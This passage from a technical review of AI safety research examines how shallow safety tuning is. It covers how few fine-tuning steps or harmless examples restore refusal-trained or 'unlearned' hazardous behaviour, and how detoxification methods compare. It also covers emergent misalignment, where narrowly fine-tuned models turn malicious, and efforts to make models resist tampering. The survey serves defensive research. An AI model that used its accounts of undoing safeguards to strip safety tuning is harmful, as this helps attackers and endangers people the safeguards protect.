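The fine-tuned model passed the control's 300-step level within 30 steps, so $r$ was at most about 0.1. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on very few stories, so I would not rely on any single one. But all six variants were ahead of the control at both 30 and 300 steps.

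A plot twist isn't a harm, and these were tiny models. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied real safety-tuned models, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, and found that safety tuning had mainly changed how a response begins. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama 2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. To see where the tuning had acted, the researchers took harmful requests $x$ with harmful answers $y$ and compared the safety-tuned model with its base model at each token position $k$:

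$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is a model's probabilities for the next token, given the request and the part of the answer before position $k$. The measure is zero where the two models agree. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, so once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-tuned model continued it much as the base model would.

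Two further results fit this account. The Llama 2 base model, which had no safety tuning, gave harmful output 68.6% of the time, but this fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, when the researchers began its responses with a refusal phrase. The safety-tuned models, which had almost never produced harmful content, did so more than half the time once a response had got past its opening without refusing.

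Qi and colleagues think the training process explains this. People who write example refusals refuse from the first word, so the examples never show an answer that starts to help and then switches to a refusal. Later training scores the model's own responses, which by then already begin with a refusal, so the model is rarely penalised for what it would have generated otherwise.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal state reflects harmfulness more clearly as a harmful response goes on, even though the model keeps writing. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training that suppresses unsafe tokens throughout the response. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression across three models rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the study's measure. This should help against jailbreaks that only get past the opening, but it is still suppression, and the measure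 gives no evidence that anything has been removed from the weights.

### How little training undoes it

If safety tuning mostly affects the first few tokens, a small amount of further training should be enough to undo it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The largest changes were again in the opening tokens.

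Benign fine-tuning can also weaken safety tuning, a finding that Qi and colleagues credit to their own 2023 study and another group's work. On the wrapper account, this happens because training on a new task can unintentionally disturb the thin layer while leaving the abilities underneath mostly unaffected.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared a model whose hazardous knowledge had been suppressed with models that had never seen the hazardous material in pretraining. The suppression method was circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. It quickly stopped working when the model was fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. The models that had never seen the material gained no hazardous knowledge from the same articles.

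Fine-tuning is not even necessary, since researchers have traced refusal to a simple internal feature that anyone holding the weights can disable.

### Recovering "unlearned" knowledge

Unlike refusal training, unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, so that even a successful jailbreak could not extract it. Several unlearning methods reduce test scores on hazardous subjects to about the level of guessing.

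Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested whether unlearning had removed the knowledge. They used Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and 1,273 four-option questions on hazardous biology from the WMDP benchmark. They tested two unlearning methods: RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activations when a hazardous subject comes up, and NPO, which trains the model away from the correct answers. For comparison, they also trained a version simply to refuse. They took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, whether or not it would have answered, so that refusals would not affect the score. They then fine-tuned each version on ten examples that did not contain the hazardous material.

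| Method | Original accuracy | After the method | After ten harmless examples | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning) | 64.4% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO (unlearning) | 64.4% | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| Refusal training | 64.4% | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

Ten harmless examples can't teach a model hazardous biology, so the knowledge that came back must already have been in the weights. With 1,000 such examples, all three versions recovered fully. For RMU, the researchers also reached 64.7% without any training, by altering only the model's internal activations as it ran. On this evidence, RMU was easier to undo than plain refusal training. NPO was harder to undo, but it lowered a general knowledge score from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it by one point.

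A multiple-choice score can overstate what an attacker gains. With one set of attacks that changed only the input, Łucki and colleagues recovered much of the RMU model's lost accuracy, but its answers in conversation were often wrong and overconfident.

Deeb and Roger approached the problem differently. If an attacker retrains a model on the very facts it should have forgotten, a good score afterwards proves little, because the training may have supplied them. So they chose facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They applied unlearning to all of the facts, retrained the model on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. Their measure was

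$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

The recovery rate was at least 88% for three unlearning methods applied to Llama 3 and three sets of facts learned in pretraining. This rate isn't corrected for guessing. For example, if the original model scored 65% on a four-option test, 88% recovery would mean a score of 57%, which is about four-fifths of the original's margin over chance. The facts were recoverable even when the researchers applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on material the model should have kept fell to 25%.

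By contrast, when the facts had been added by the researchers through fine-tuning, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. Evaluations that teach a model invented facts and then unlearn them may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is for the knowledge that matters.

### A change that comes close to removal

Lee and colleagues' third model, which started from random weights, suggests a way to remove a skill rather than just suppress it. Developers already use distillation, which trains a new model to imitate another's outputs, to make smaller, cheaper models. If they first suppress a skill and then distil the result into a new network with random weights, the new model copies the old one's behaviour but not its suppressed abilities. In the language and arithmetic experiments, some of these distilled models relearned the skill almost as slowly as models that had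 never seen it.

Distilling from scratch is costly, so the researchers also tried damaging the suppressed model's weights and repairing it by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing left of the old weights). A larger $\alpha$ slowed relearning and required more computation for the repair. At its strongest, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80% as much computation.

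The method worked less well on a realistic model. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, tested with the WMDP questions, it slowed relearning but lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by nearly 5%. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect the cause was too little repair training, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining. They may be right, but confirming it would take a developer with a full training budget.

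### Knowledge has to come from somewhere

Removal protects a model only to the extent that the lost behaviour is hard to learn. If a change passes the test with $r$ near 1 but the control can learn the behaviour from a few dozen examples, the changed model can also learn it from a few dozen. This is likely true of many propensities.

Training a model on some facts does not teach it others. Deeb and Roger trained a model on four-fifths of a list of randomly generated birthdays it had never seen, and it scored at most 31.2% on the rest, not far above guessing. It could have learned the remaining birthdays only from data that contained them. Compliance generalises much better. After training on 100 harmful examples, Qi and colleagues' model complied with most of a separate set of 330 requests. The comparison is imperfect because the base model underneath Llama 2's safety tuning already complied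 with most of those requests, so the fine-tuned model had an earlier tendency to return to.

Better evidence comes from models whose pretraining data had been filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues found that these models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and that a few examples in the prompt were enough to bring out harmful behaviour. They hypothesise that filtering fails here because toxicity and attempted compliance don't require the kind of precise knowledge that comes from only a small part of the training data. This fits the results so far. It also fits Łucki and colleagues' observation that preference tuning, a common kind of safety training, tends to obscure unwanted material in a model without eliminating it.

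### Two hard cases

Persuasive hate speech depends on both a propensity and a skill. Hostility towards a group is a tone that a few examples can set, but persuasion takes fluent writing, a sense of what the audience fears, and some grasp of how arguments work. A model needs the same skill to draft a charity appeal or a campaign speech, so a developer can't remove it and still have a useful product. Persuasive hate speech also draws on specific knowledge, such as a community's coded vocabulary or a local grievance, but a user can type most of that into the prompt. I expect persuasive hate speech would return about as easily as crude hate speech in any model that writes well, but I know of no study that has tested this with a control.

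Malicious code is harder to classify because it depends more on real knowledge. Willingness to write it is a propensity. General programming ability counts as knowledge because it takes a great deal of data to acquire, but honest users want it too. Specialised material on breaking into systems falls between the two, and defenders also study much of it. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether data filtering can limit offensive hacking without also limiting defensive work.

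Tests of removal are also weaker for malicious code. Deeb and Roger's method requires facts that are independent of one another, and they say coding ability is hard to divide that way because practice on one program helps with the next. Łucki and colleagues found a much smaller gap between original and unlearned models on cybersecurity questions than on biology questions, which made the recovery figures too volatile to include in their main results. For now, a claim to have removed a model's ability to write malicious code would be hard to check, and I would treat it as a claim about suppression until shown otherwise.

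### From "suppressed" to "anyone can recover it"

Suppression is unreliable in open-weight models because the weights still contain what produces the behaviour, the adversary has the weights, and recovering the behaviour has taken few resources in nearly every test. Most people have never fine-tuned a model, but one person can restore the behaviour and publish the result for everyone else to use, as has happened with thousands of altered models on Hugging Face.

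Deeb and Roger concede that safety does not strictly require removal, because many attackers would give up or turn to something else if recovery were difficult enough. Casper and colleagues take a similar view of the whole field. They argue that an attacker with enough data and training can undo any safeguard, so a realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning difficult enough to deter attackers. That is a reasonable standard for a safeguard, as it is for most locks.

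Requiring attackers to use more computation is a weak defence. According to Casper and colleagues, the best tamper resistance confirmed by outside testers withstands several hundred training steps, and even an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues observe that someone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment, code and skill to run many more. Most of the difficulty lies in getting started, so methods that raise the number of steps an attack needs may deter fewer people than the figures suggest.

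The need for data could be a better barrier. The team that built the WMDP datasets and tests reported spending over $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting good material for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. They also say that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset relates to the damage it can do. This barrier exists only where the model lacks the knowledge. If the knowledge is only suppressed, ten harmless examples may be enough to recover it, and an attacker who wants insults or compliance needs very little data. If a model never learned the hazardous material, someone who downloads an altered copy gets a compliant model but still has to find the missing knowledge elsewhere.

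## Detoxifying a model whose weights the defender controls

Detoxification means changing a model, or how it selects words, so that it produces less harmful text. An operator may need it because the base model learned abusive language from web text, or because someone else's fine-tuning made the model harmful. If the operator keeps the weights private, suppression is often enough. Most of the research concerns offensive language, so a method that removes slurs may still let the model give a fraudster a polite, useful answer.

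### How researchers measure toxicity

The standard test is *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), which took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, cut each in half, and had language models continue the first half. Perspective API, a widely used commercial classifier, then scored each continuation from 0 to 1. The score is the probability that a text is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. A text at 0.9 is therefore more likely to be toxic than one at 0.6, but not necessarily nastier.

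Models produce different text each time, so Gehman and colleagues drew 25 continuations for every prompt. Their main measure, expected maximum toxicity, takes the worst of the 25 and averages over all prompts. In notation close to that of *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a later multilingual benchmark, it is

$$\mathrm{EMT}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal P}\max_{i\le K} t(f_i(p))$$

where $\mathcal P$ is the set of prompts, $f_i(p)$ is the $i$-th of $K$ continuations, and $t$ is the classifier's score. They also reported toxicity probability, the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more.

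GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 48% on harmless prompts. On toxic prompts, the figures were 0.75 and 88%. Toxicity probability is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, so a 2.6% chance for each continuation would produce the 48% figure. With ten continuations, the number used in *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, the same 2.6% chance would give only 23%. Results are therefore comparable only between tests that draw the same number of continuations.

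Newer open models still continue toxic prompts with more toxic text. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports an expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts of 0.86 for Mistral 7B and 0.84 for Gemma 7B, while harmless prompts generally led to harmless output. These figures can't be compared directly with GPT-2's because the prompts came from a different collection.

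All of this depends on the classifier. Gehman and colleagues note that such tools overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minorities or is written in African American English, partly because the tools rely on particular words. When members of the team judged 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 texts, they agreed with Perspective API on 88% of the web documents and 80% of the GPT-2 texts.

Classifier errors matter more once a model has become less toxic. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate the output of detoxified models, and their ratings showed that detoxification had helped. But after the strongest measures, most of the continuations that Perspective API scored above 0.75 were false alarms. In the output of one heavily filtered model, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering the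 score further might only have taught the model to avoid the subject. Human judgement isn't a firm standard either, since the raters agreed only moderately (0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

Research also tends to measure the kinds of toxicity that are easier to label. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 372 studies and found that most dealt with slurs, stereotypes and profanity. Hostility can also come through sarcasm or euphemism, and a good toxicity score is weak evidence that a model avoids hostility of that kind.

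### Further training on clean text

The simplest remedy is more pretraining on less toxic text. Gehman and colleagues scored a large web collection with Perspective API, kept the least toxic 2% (about 150,000 documents), and continued training GPT-2 on them. Toxicity probability fell from 48% to 23% on harmless prompts and from 88% to 59% on toxic prompts.

They also trained GPT-2 on toxic documents from the same collection, which raised the first figure to 77% and the second to 96%. The same procedure can therefore make a model more toxic, but this hardly matters while the operator holds the only copy of the weights.

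Selecting text with a biased classifier has side effects. Welbl and colleagues measured them in models they trained from scratch on filtered text, which a developer can do but someone who inherits a finished model seldom can. Their strictest filter kept 22% of the documents and cut toxicity probability on harmless prompts from 44% to 17%. The resulting model predicted ordinary text about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered text. Filtering also lowered accuracy at guessing a passage's last word from 50.1% to 34.9%.

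Filtering harmed prediction more for some groups than for others. The unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but the model trained on filtered text did worse on text about women. Prediction also worsened more for text about marginalised ethnic groups than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African American English than for those in what the study calls White Aligned English. The classifier had removed too much harmless writing by and about these groups, so the model learned less of it. An operator who continues training on text chosen in the same way should expect some of the same bias, although Welbl and colleagues did not test that case.

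A model trained on little abuse is also somewhat worse at recognising it. When Welbl and colleagues built a toxicity classifier on the filtered model's internal states, its score dropped from 0.78 to 0.73 out of 1. This is a real drawback for a firm that wants the same model to help its moderators.

### Steering at decoding time

The weights give every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. Decoding turns these scores into probabilities and picks a token, and an operator can intervene there without retraining the model.

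Banning words reduces toxicity only slightly. When Gehman and colleagues blocked GPT-2 from producing anything on a list of slurs and swearwords, toxicity probability on harmless prompts fell from 48% to 43%. PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it generates text, lowered it to 17%, but each continuation took 14 seconds, compared with 0.2 for GPT-2 alone.

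Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, found a cheaper approach. They fine-tuned one copy of a small language model on comments that human raters considered harmless (the expert) and another on comments that at least half the raters considered toxic (the anti-expert). At every step, the system does the following:

1. The base model, the expert and the anti-expert each compute logits for the next token.
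2. The system discards every token that the base model considers implausible.
3. It subtracts the anti-expert's logits from the expert's, multiplies the difference by a number $a$, and adds the result to the base model's logits:

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + a\,(z_{\text{expert}} - z_{\text{anti}})$$

4. It converts the new logits into probabilities and draws a token.

A token's logit rises if the expert scores it higher than the anti-expert does. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, a toxic one with a base logit of 2 and a benign one with a base logit of 1. Let the bracketed difference be −2 for the toxic token and +1 for the benign one. At $a=0$ the base model is unchanged, and the toxic token has probability $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or 73%. At $a=1$ the logits become 0 and 2, and the toxic token's probability falls to $1/(1+e^2)$, or 12%.

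| $a$ | Toxic token's logit | Benign token's logit | Probability of the toxic token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 38% |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 12% |
| 2 | −2 | 3 | 0.7% |

Whoever runs the model sets $a$. Liu and colleagues chose 2 after comparing the toxicity and fluency of the output at different values. Their tests on GPT-2 Large, with 10,000 harmless prompts (1,000 for PPLM), gave these results. Another model computed the output's perplexity, which is lower for more fluent text.

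| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 51.8% | 32.6 |
| Further training on clean text | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| GeDi (reweights tokens with one small helper model) | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 |

PPLM had almost no effect in Liu and colleagues' tests, although it had been the best method in Gehman and colleagues' comparison. In tests by Welbl and colleagues it fell in between, reducing toxicity probability from 44% to 25%. The three teams used different base models, and Liu and colleagues retrained PPLM's classifier, so a ranking from any one study may not hold for other models.

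The anti-expert needs little data. DExperts matched GeDi's expected maximum toxicity with an anti-expert trained on about 650 toxic comments for three minutes on one graphics processor. DExperts also reduced toxicity probability from 51.5% to 11.1% on a small version of GPT-3, which Liu and colleagues could access only through an OpenAI interface that returned just the 100 most likely tokens.

The improvement was smaller in human ratings than in the classifier's scores. In paired comparisons on 120 prompts, people rated the DExperts text as less toxic 10% more often than the GPT-2 text. Most continuations of harmless prompts were harmless anyway, so many pairs differed little in toxicity. The expert and anti-expert were also trained on comments that Jigsaw, the maker of Perspective API, had published for a competition, so part of the gain may come from a shared definition of toxicity.

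The second step of the procedure, which keeps the output fluent, may be a weakness with a thoroughly toxic model, because DExperts can choose only among tokens that are already likely under the base model. Some of these tokens are usually harmless with GPT-2, but few might be with a model like GPT-4chan. Liu and colleagues did not test such a model. The operator also has to run three models for every token.

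Newer work tries to do without the helpers. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) adjusts the numerical form of the input as the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. *DSCD* (2025) presents what its full title calls "self-constrained" decoding. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) draws attention to kinds of toxicity missing from the labelled data, a problem that better decoding cannot fix. For example, an anti-expert trained on English news comments has no examples of a forum's newest coded insults to learn from.

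### Preference tuning and what it leaves behind

Preference tuning changes the weights. The most studied version, direct preference optimization or DPO, uses pairs of continuations for the same prompt $x$, a preferred one $y_+$ and a rejected one $y_-$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

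Here $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives those of a frozen copy of the original, $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the training reacts to a difference. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred text more than the original did. Comparing the model with its frozen copy also discourages large changes.

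*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examined how DPO changes GPT-2 medium internally. (This is a different team from the Lee and colleagues who studied distillation.) The team made 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, each with one that GPT-2 wrote normally and one that PPLM steered towards abuse. On 1,199 prompts known to draw out extremely toxic text, DPO reduced the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. Perplexity on ordinary text rose slightly, from 21.7 to 23.3.

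To see where the toxicity had gone, they examined the neurons in the model's layers. As a model processes text, it carries a running list of numbers $\mathbf x$ from layer to layer, and each neuron adds something to it. What a layer's neurons add together is

$$\sum_i m_i\,\mathbf v_i,\qquad m_i=\sigma(\mathbf k_i\cdot\mathbf x)$$

The vector $\mathbf k_i$ determines when neuron $i$ responds, $m_i$ is how strongly it responds, and $\mathbf v_i$ is what it adds. Here $\sigma$ is the neuron's response curve. Some of GPT-2's neurons have a $\mathbf v_i$ that makes slurs and insults more likely.

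DPO left those vectors, and every other weight, practically unchanged. But many tiny adjustments in earlier layers added up to a shift in $\mathbf x$ that kept it away from the region where the toxic neurons respond, so $m_i$ fell while $\mathbf v_i$ barely changed. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the toxic features without removing them. They confirmed this by editing a handful of weights directly, with no training. Toxicity returned to 0.458, and perplexity did not get worse.

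*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) later disputed part of this account; Lee was also on the team. In four models, including Llama 3.1 8B and the same GPT-2, the team set only the toxic neurons to the activity they have after DPO. If quieter toxic neurons explained the reduction in toxicity, this should have reproduced most of it. It reproduced between 2.5% and 24%, with the highest figure for GPT-2.

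The rest came from small shifts across all neurons. Roughly half moved towards less toxicity and half towards more, with a net reduction. Some of those that moved towards less toxicity were neurons that push away from toxic words and now responded more strongly. Yang and colleagues matched or came close to DPO's effect by copying the shifts of every neuron that had moved towards less toxicity.

The two papers disagree about the mechanism but agree that harmful capabilities remain in the weights. Yang and colleagues describe these capabilities, learned in pretraining, as "merely thinly masked", and they suspect that a small disturbance almost anywhere in the network could bring them back. That would make the safeguard more fragile than in Lee and colleagues' original account, which put the risk in a few known places. However, Yang and colleagues' analysis assumes that a single direction in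 the model's internal space represents toxicity. When they tried several directions on GPT-2, neurons that reduced one kind of toxicity sometimes increased another, and the neurons no longer fell into neat groups.

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) report in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* that fine-tuning easily undoes detoxification with DPO and similar methods. Their alternative, REPO, works token by token to make the model's internal representation of a toxic continuation resemble that of its benign counterpart. They say that REPO edits the neurons that encode toxicity more deeply and withstands relearning attacks that defeat earlier methods. If so, it would be the first method in this section to come close to removing toxicity, though the evidence so far comes from attacks run by its designers.

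### Damping activations as the model runs

An operator who has found a toxic direction inside a model can also subtract it during generation. Lee and colleagues did this with GPT-2 and reduced toxicity to 0.245, close to DPO's 0.208, with nearly the same increase in perplexity. Subtracting what a single toxic neuron adds brought toxicity to 0.305.

Yang and colleagues turned their own findings into a gentler version. They selected 55% of the neurons, lowered by 1% the activity of those that push towards toxicity, and strengthened those that push away from it by the same proportion. (For neurons with negative activity, the signs are reversed.)

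| Model | Toxicity before | After DPO | After activation editing | Text overlap before | After DPO | After activation editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.193 | 0.195 | 0.183 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.196 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.216 | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.210 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.125 | 0.221 | 0.223 | 0.202 |

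Text overlap, a rough check on general quality, measures how closely the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences match the originals. Activation editing lowered it in every model. Yang and colleagues say their method outperforms DPO, but the gap is large only for Mistral, and there is none for Llama. Stronger settings can do real damage. In a variant that finds the toxic direction from just five swearwords and five friendly words, the most aggressive setting raised Llama's log perplexity from 1.94 to 5.82, which means ordinary perplexity rose from about 7 to more than 300.

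GPT-2 Medium starts at a toxicity score of 0.545 in this table, but Lee and colleagues measured 0.453 on the same prompts with a different classifier. Scores from separate papers are therefore hard to compare even when the model and prompts match.

### Editing the weights directly

An operator can try to find the weights responsible for toxic output and change only those, instead of training the model on thousands of pairs. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (2024) introduces DINM, which starts from one example of an unsafe request. It locates a region of the network that it treats as toxic and edits the weights there towards a safe response, under a constraint meant to preserve general knowledge. It also adds a safety instruction to the prompt. A single example improved behaviour across several categories of unsafe request, with a fairly small loss of general ability.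 Unlike the methods so far, DINM targets compliance with harmful requests as well as abusive language.

Later tests were less favourable. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) found that the results depend heavily on which model an operator edits, how many kinds of attack the edit has to cover, and the language of the request. The study also counts degenerate responses separately from safe ones, so a model that produces gibberish after an edit isn't mistaken for a detoxified one.

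ProFS uses projection, a piece of linear algebra that deletes chosen directions from everything a layer writes. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) describes the steps:

1. Run pairs of toxic and non-toxic text through the model and record its internal representation of each.
2. Subtract one from the other within each pair and centre the differences.
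3. Use singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a set of vectors, to extract the dominant toxic directions. These become the columns of a matrix $V$.
4. Build the projector $P=I-VV^{\top}$ and replace each selected weight matrix $W$ with $PW$.

For example, suppose the toxic direction is $(0.6,\,0.8)$ and a neuron adds $(1,\,2)$ to the running list of numbers. The part along the toxic direction has length $0.6\times1+0.8\times2=2.2$. Subtracting $2.2\times(0.6,\,0.8)$ leaves $(-0.32,\,0.24)$, which has no component in the toxic direction but preserves the rest of the neuron's function.

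Projection deletes information from the weights, so nobody can recover the original $W$ from $PW$ alone, whereas DPO leaves the toxic vectors intact. But ProFS edits only selected matrices, and further training can restore the deleted directions. ProFS also deletes anything harmless that shares those directions, and Yang and colleagues' difficulty with multiple toxic directions suggests that $V$ is hard to choose well.

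### Models that turned harmful after narrow fine-tuning

A well-behaved model can also become malicious in general after it is fine-tuned on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 examples per subject. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice listed crimes. The effect also appeared in models without safety training.

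Wang and colleagues then compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, which splits this activity into many separate features. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", responds most strongly to speech by morally dubious characters. Turning it up in the normal GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and turning it down in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. The model seems to have learned such characters in pretraining, and fine-tuning on bad advice makes it more likely to respond like one.

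Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and returned misaligned models to nearly their normal rate of such answers. The team searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

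If fine-tuning has strengthened an existing character, a little more fine-tuning should weaken it again. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been fine-tuned on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, misaligned answers had dropped to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested twelve kinds of harmful training data against twelve kinds of repair data on an open model, Qwen2.5-14B. Misalignment was low after most of the repairs, whether or not the repair data resembled the harmful data, and results were similar on two other open models.

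However, on a broader set of tests, Wang and colleagues found that some harmful behaviours had not returned to normal after 180 steps. The model they repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one they repaired with secure code. They suspect that unrelated data mainly suppresses the spread of the misbehaviour, without undoing what the model originally learned.

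*Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives stronger evidence for that. The study trained the same kind of misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation, far more than Wang and colleagues used. In the standard test, the repaired model gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time. Under a system prompt about coding, it still gave a substantial number of them on two of the eight test questions, while a GPT-4o that had never been fine-tuned gave none. The harmful behaviour persisted in situations that resembled the training that had caused it, so an operator who checks a repair only with general questions would miss it.

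The speed of the repair may partly be an artefact of the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), realignment looked almost instant until the researchers evened out superficial properties of the data while keeping its meaning. After that, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Models misaligned on purpose can be even harder to realign. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) put Llama 3.1 through five such cycles. Realigning it with a popular human-preference dataset lowered its unsafety score only from 0.74 to 0.63 in the first round, and the score later settled near 0.77. Reversing the pairs used to misalign the model worked best, but it did not return the model to its starting point, and the model's usefulness declined modestly in the process.

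Prevention looks easier. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both from families of very large models. The models usually learned the intended task before they became harmful, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature become more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before their tests detected any misbehaviour. An operator with access to the model's internals could use that feature as a warning.

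If training has to continue, removing the misaligned directions completely may work better than penalising them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an earlier method that penalised misaligned features during fine-tuning, but training had bypassed the penalty by the second pass through the data. In the paper's own experiments, which projected the persona directions out completely, the misalignment had not returned by that point. An operator who still has a copy of the model from before the bad fine-tuning can go back to it instead of having to determine whether a repair worked.

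### In the weights or in the code

An operator who never releases the model can choose among these methods by cost, side effects and the kind of harm. After release, an adversary can leave out a defence in the decoding code or the prompt, but has to do some work to undo a change in the weights.

| Method | Where it is located | Main drawback for the operator | After release, if an adversary has the weights |
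|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on clean text | Weights | Can weaken the model on text by and about marginalised groups | Stays in the copy; the same training on toxic text reverses it |
| DExperts | Decoding code | Three models to run, less fluent output | Left out at no cost |
| Preference tuning (DPO) | Weights | Slight loss of fluency | Stays in the copy; a small edit undid it in GPT-2 |
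| REPO | Weights | Little independent evidence yet | Stays in the copy; its designers report resistance to relearning |
| Activation damping | Code that runs the model | Some loss of text quality | Left out at no cost |
| Knowledge editing (DINM) | Weights, plus an added instruction | Results vary with model and language | The edit stays until further training or editing changes it; the instruction can be left out |
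| Projection (ProFS) | Weights | May delete harmless material in the same directions | Stays until further training writes the directions back |
| Retraining after emergent misalignment | Weights | Harm can persist in contexts like the original training | Stays in the copy; renewed harmful training can reverse it |

Detoxifying a model's weights still has some value after release, mostly for honest users. Someone who downloads the model to write product descriptions is less likely to see an unprovoked slur, without having to install anything else. A decoding method helps that person only if their software includes it.

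A developer who published DExperts with the weights would also have to release the anti-expert, a small but working toxic model that adversaries could use immediately. The developer could instead keep the anti-expert private and fine-tune the main model on text generated with DExperts, but an adversary could make the released model toxic again by fine-tuning it.

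## Training a model to resist harmful fine-tuning

Because further training can undo detoxification, some researchers change the model before release so that harmful fine-tuning fails, takes much longer, or ruins the model for every purpose. In their designers' tests, several of these methods withstood attacks that remove ordinary safety tuning in minutes, but the best-known methods did much worse when other teams tested them.

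### What the defender wants

Tamper resistance is easy to achieve if the model doesn't have to be useful. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer could overwrite the weights with noise. A definition of tamper resistance therefore has to cover ordinary performance as well as harmful performance.

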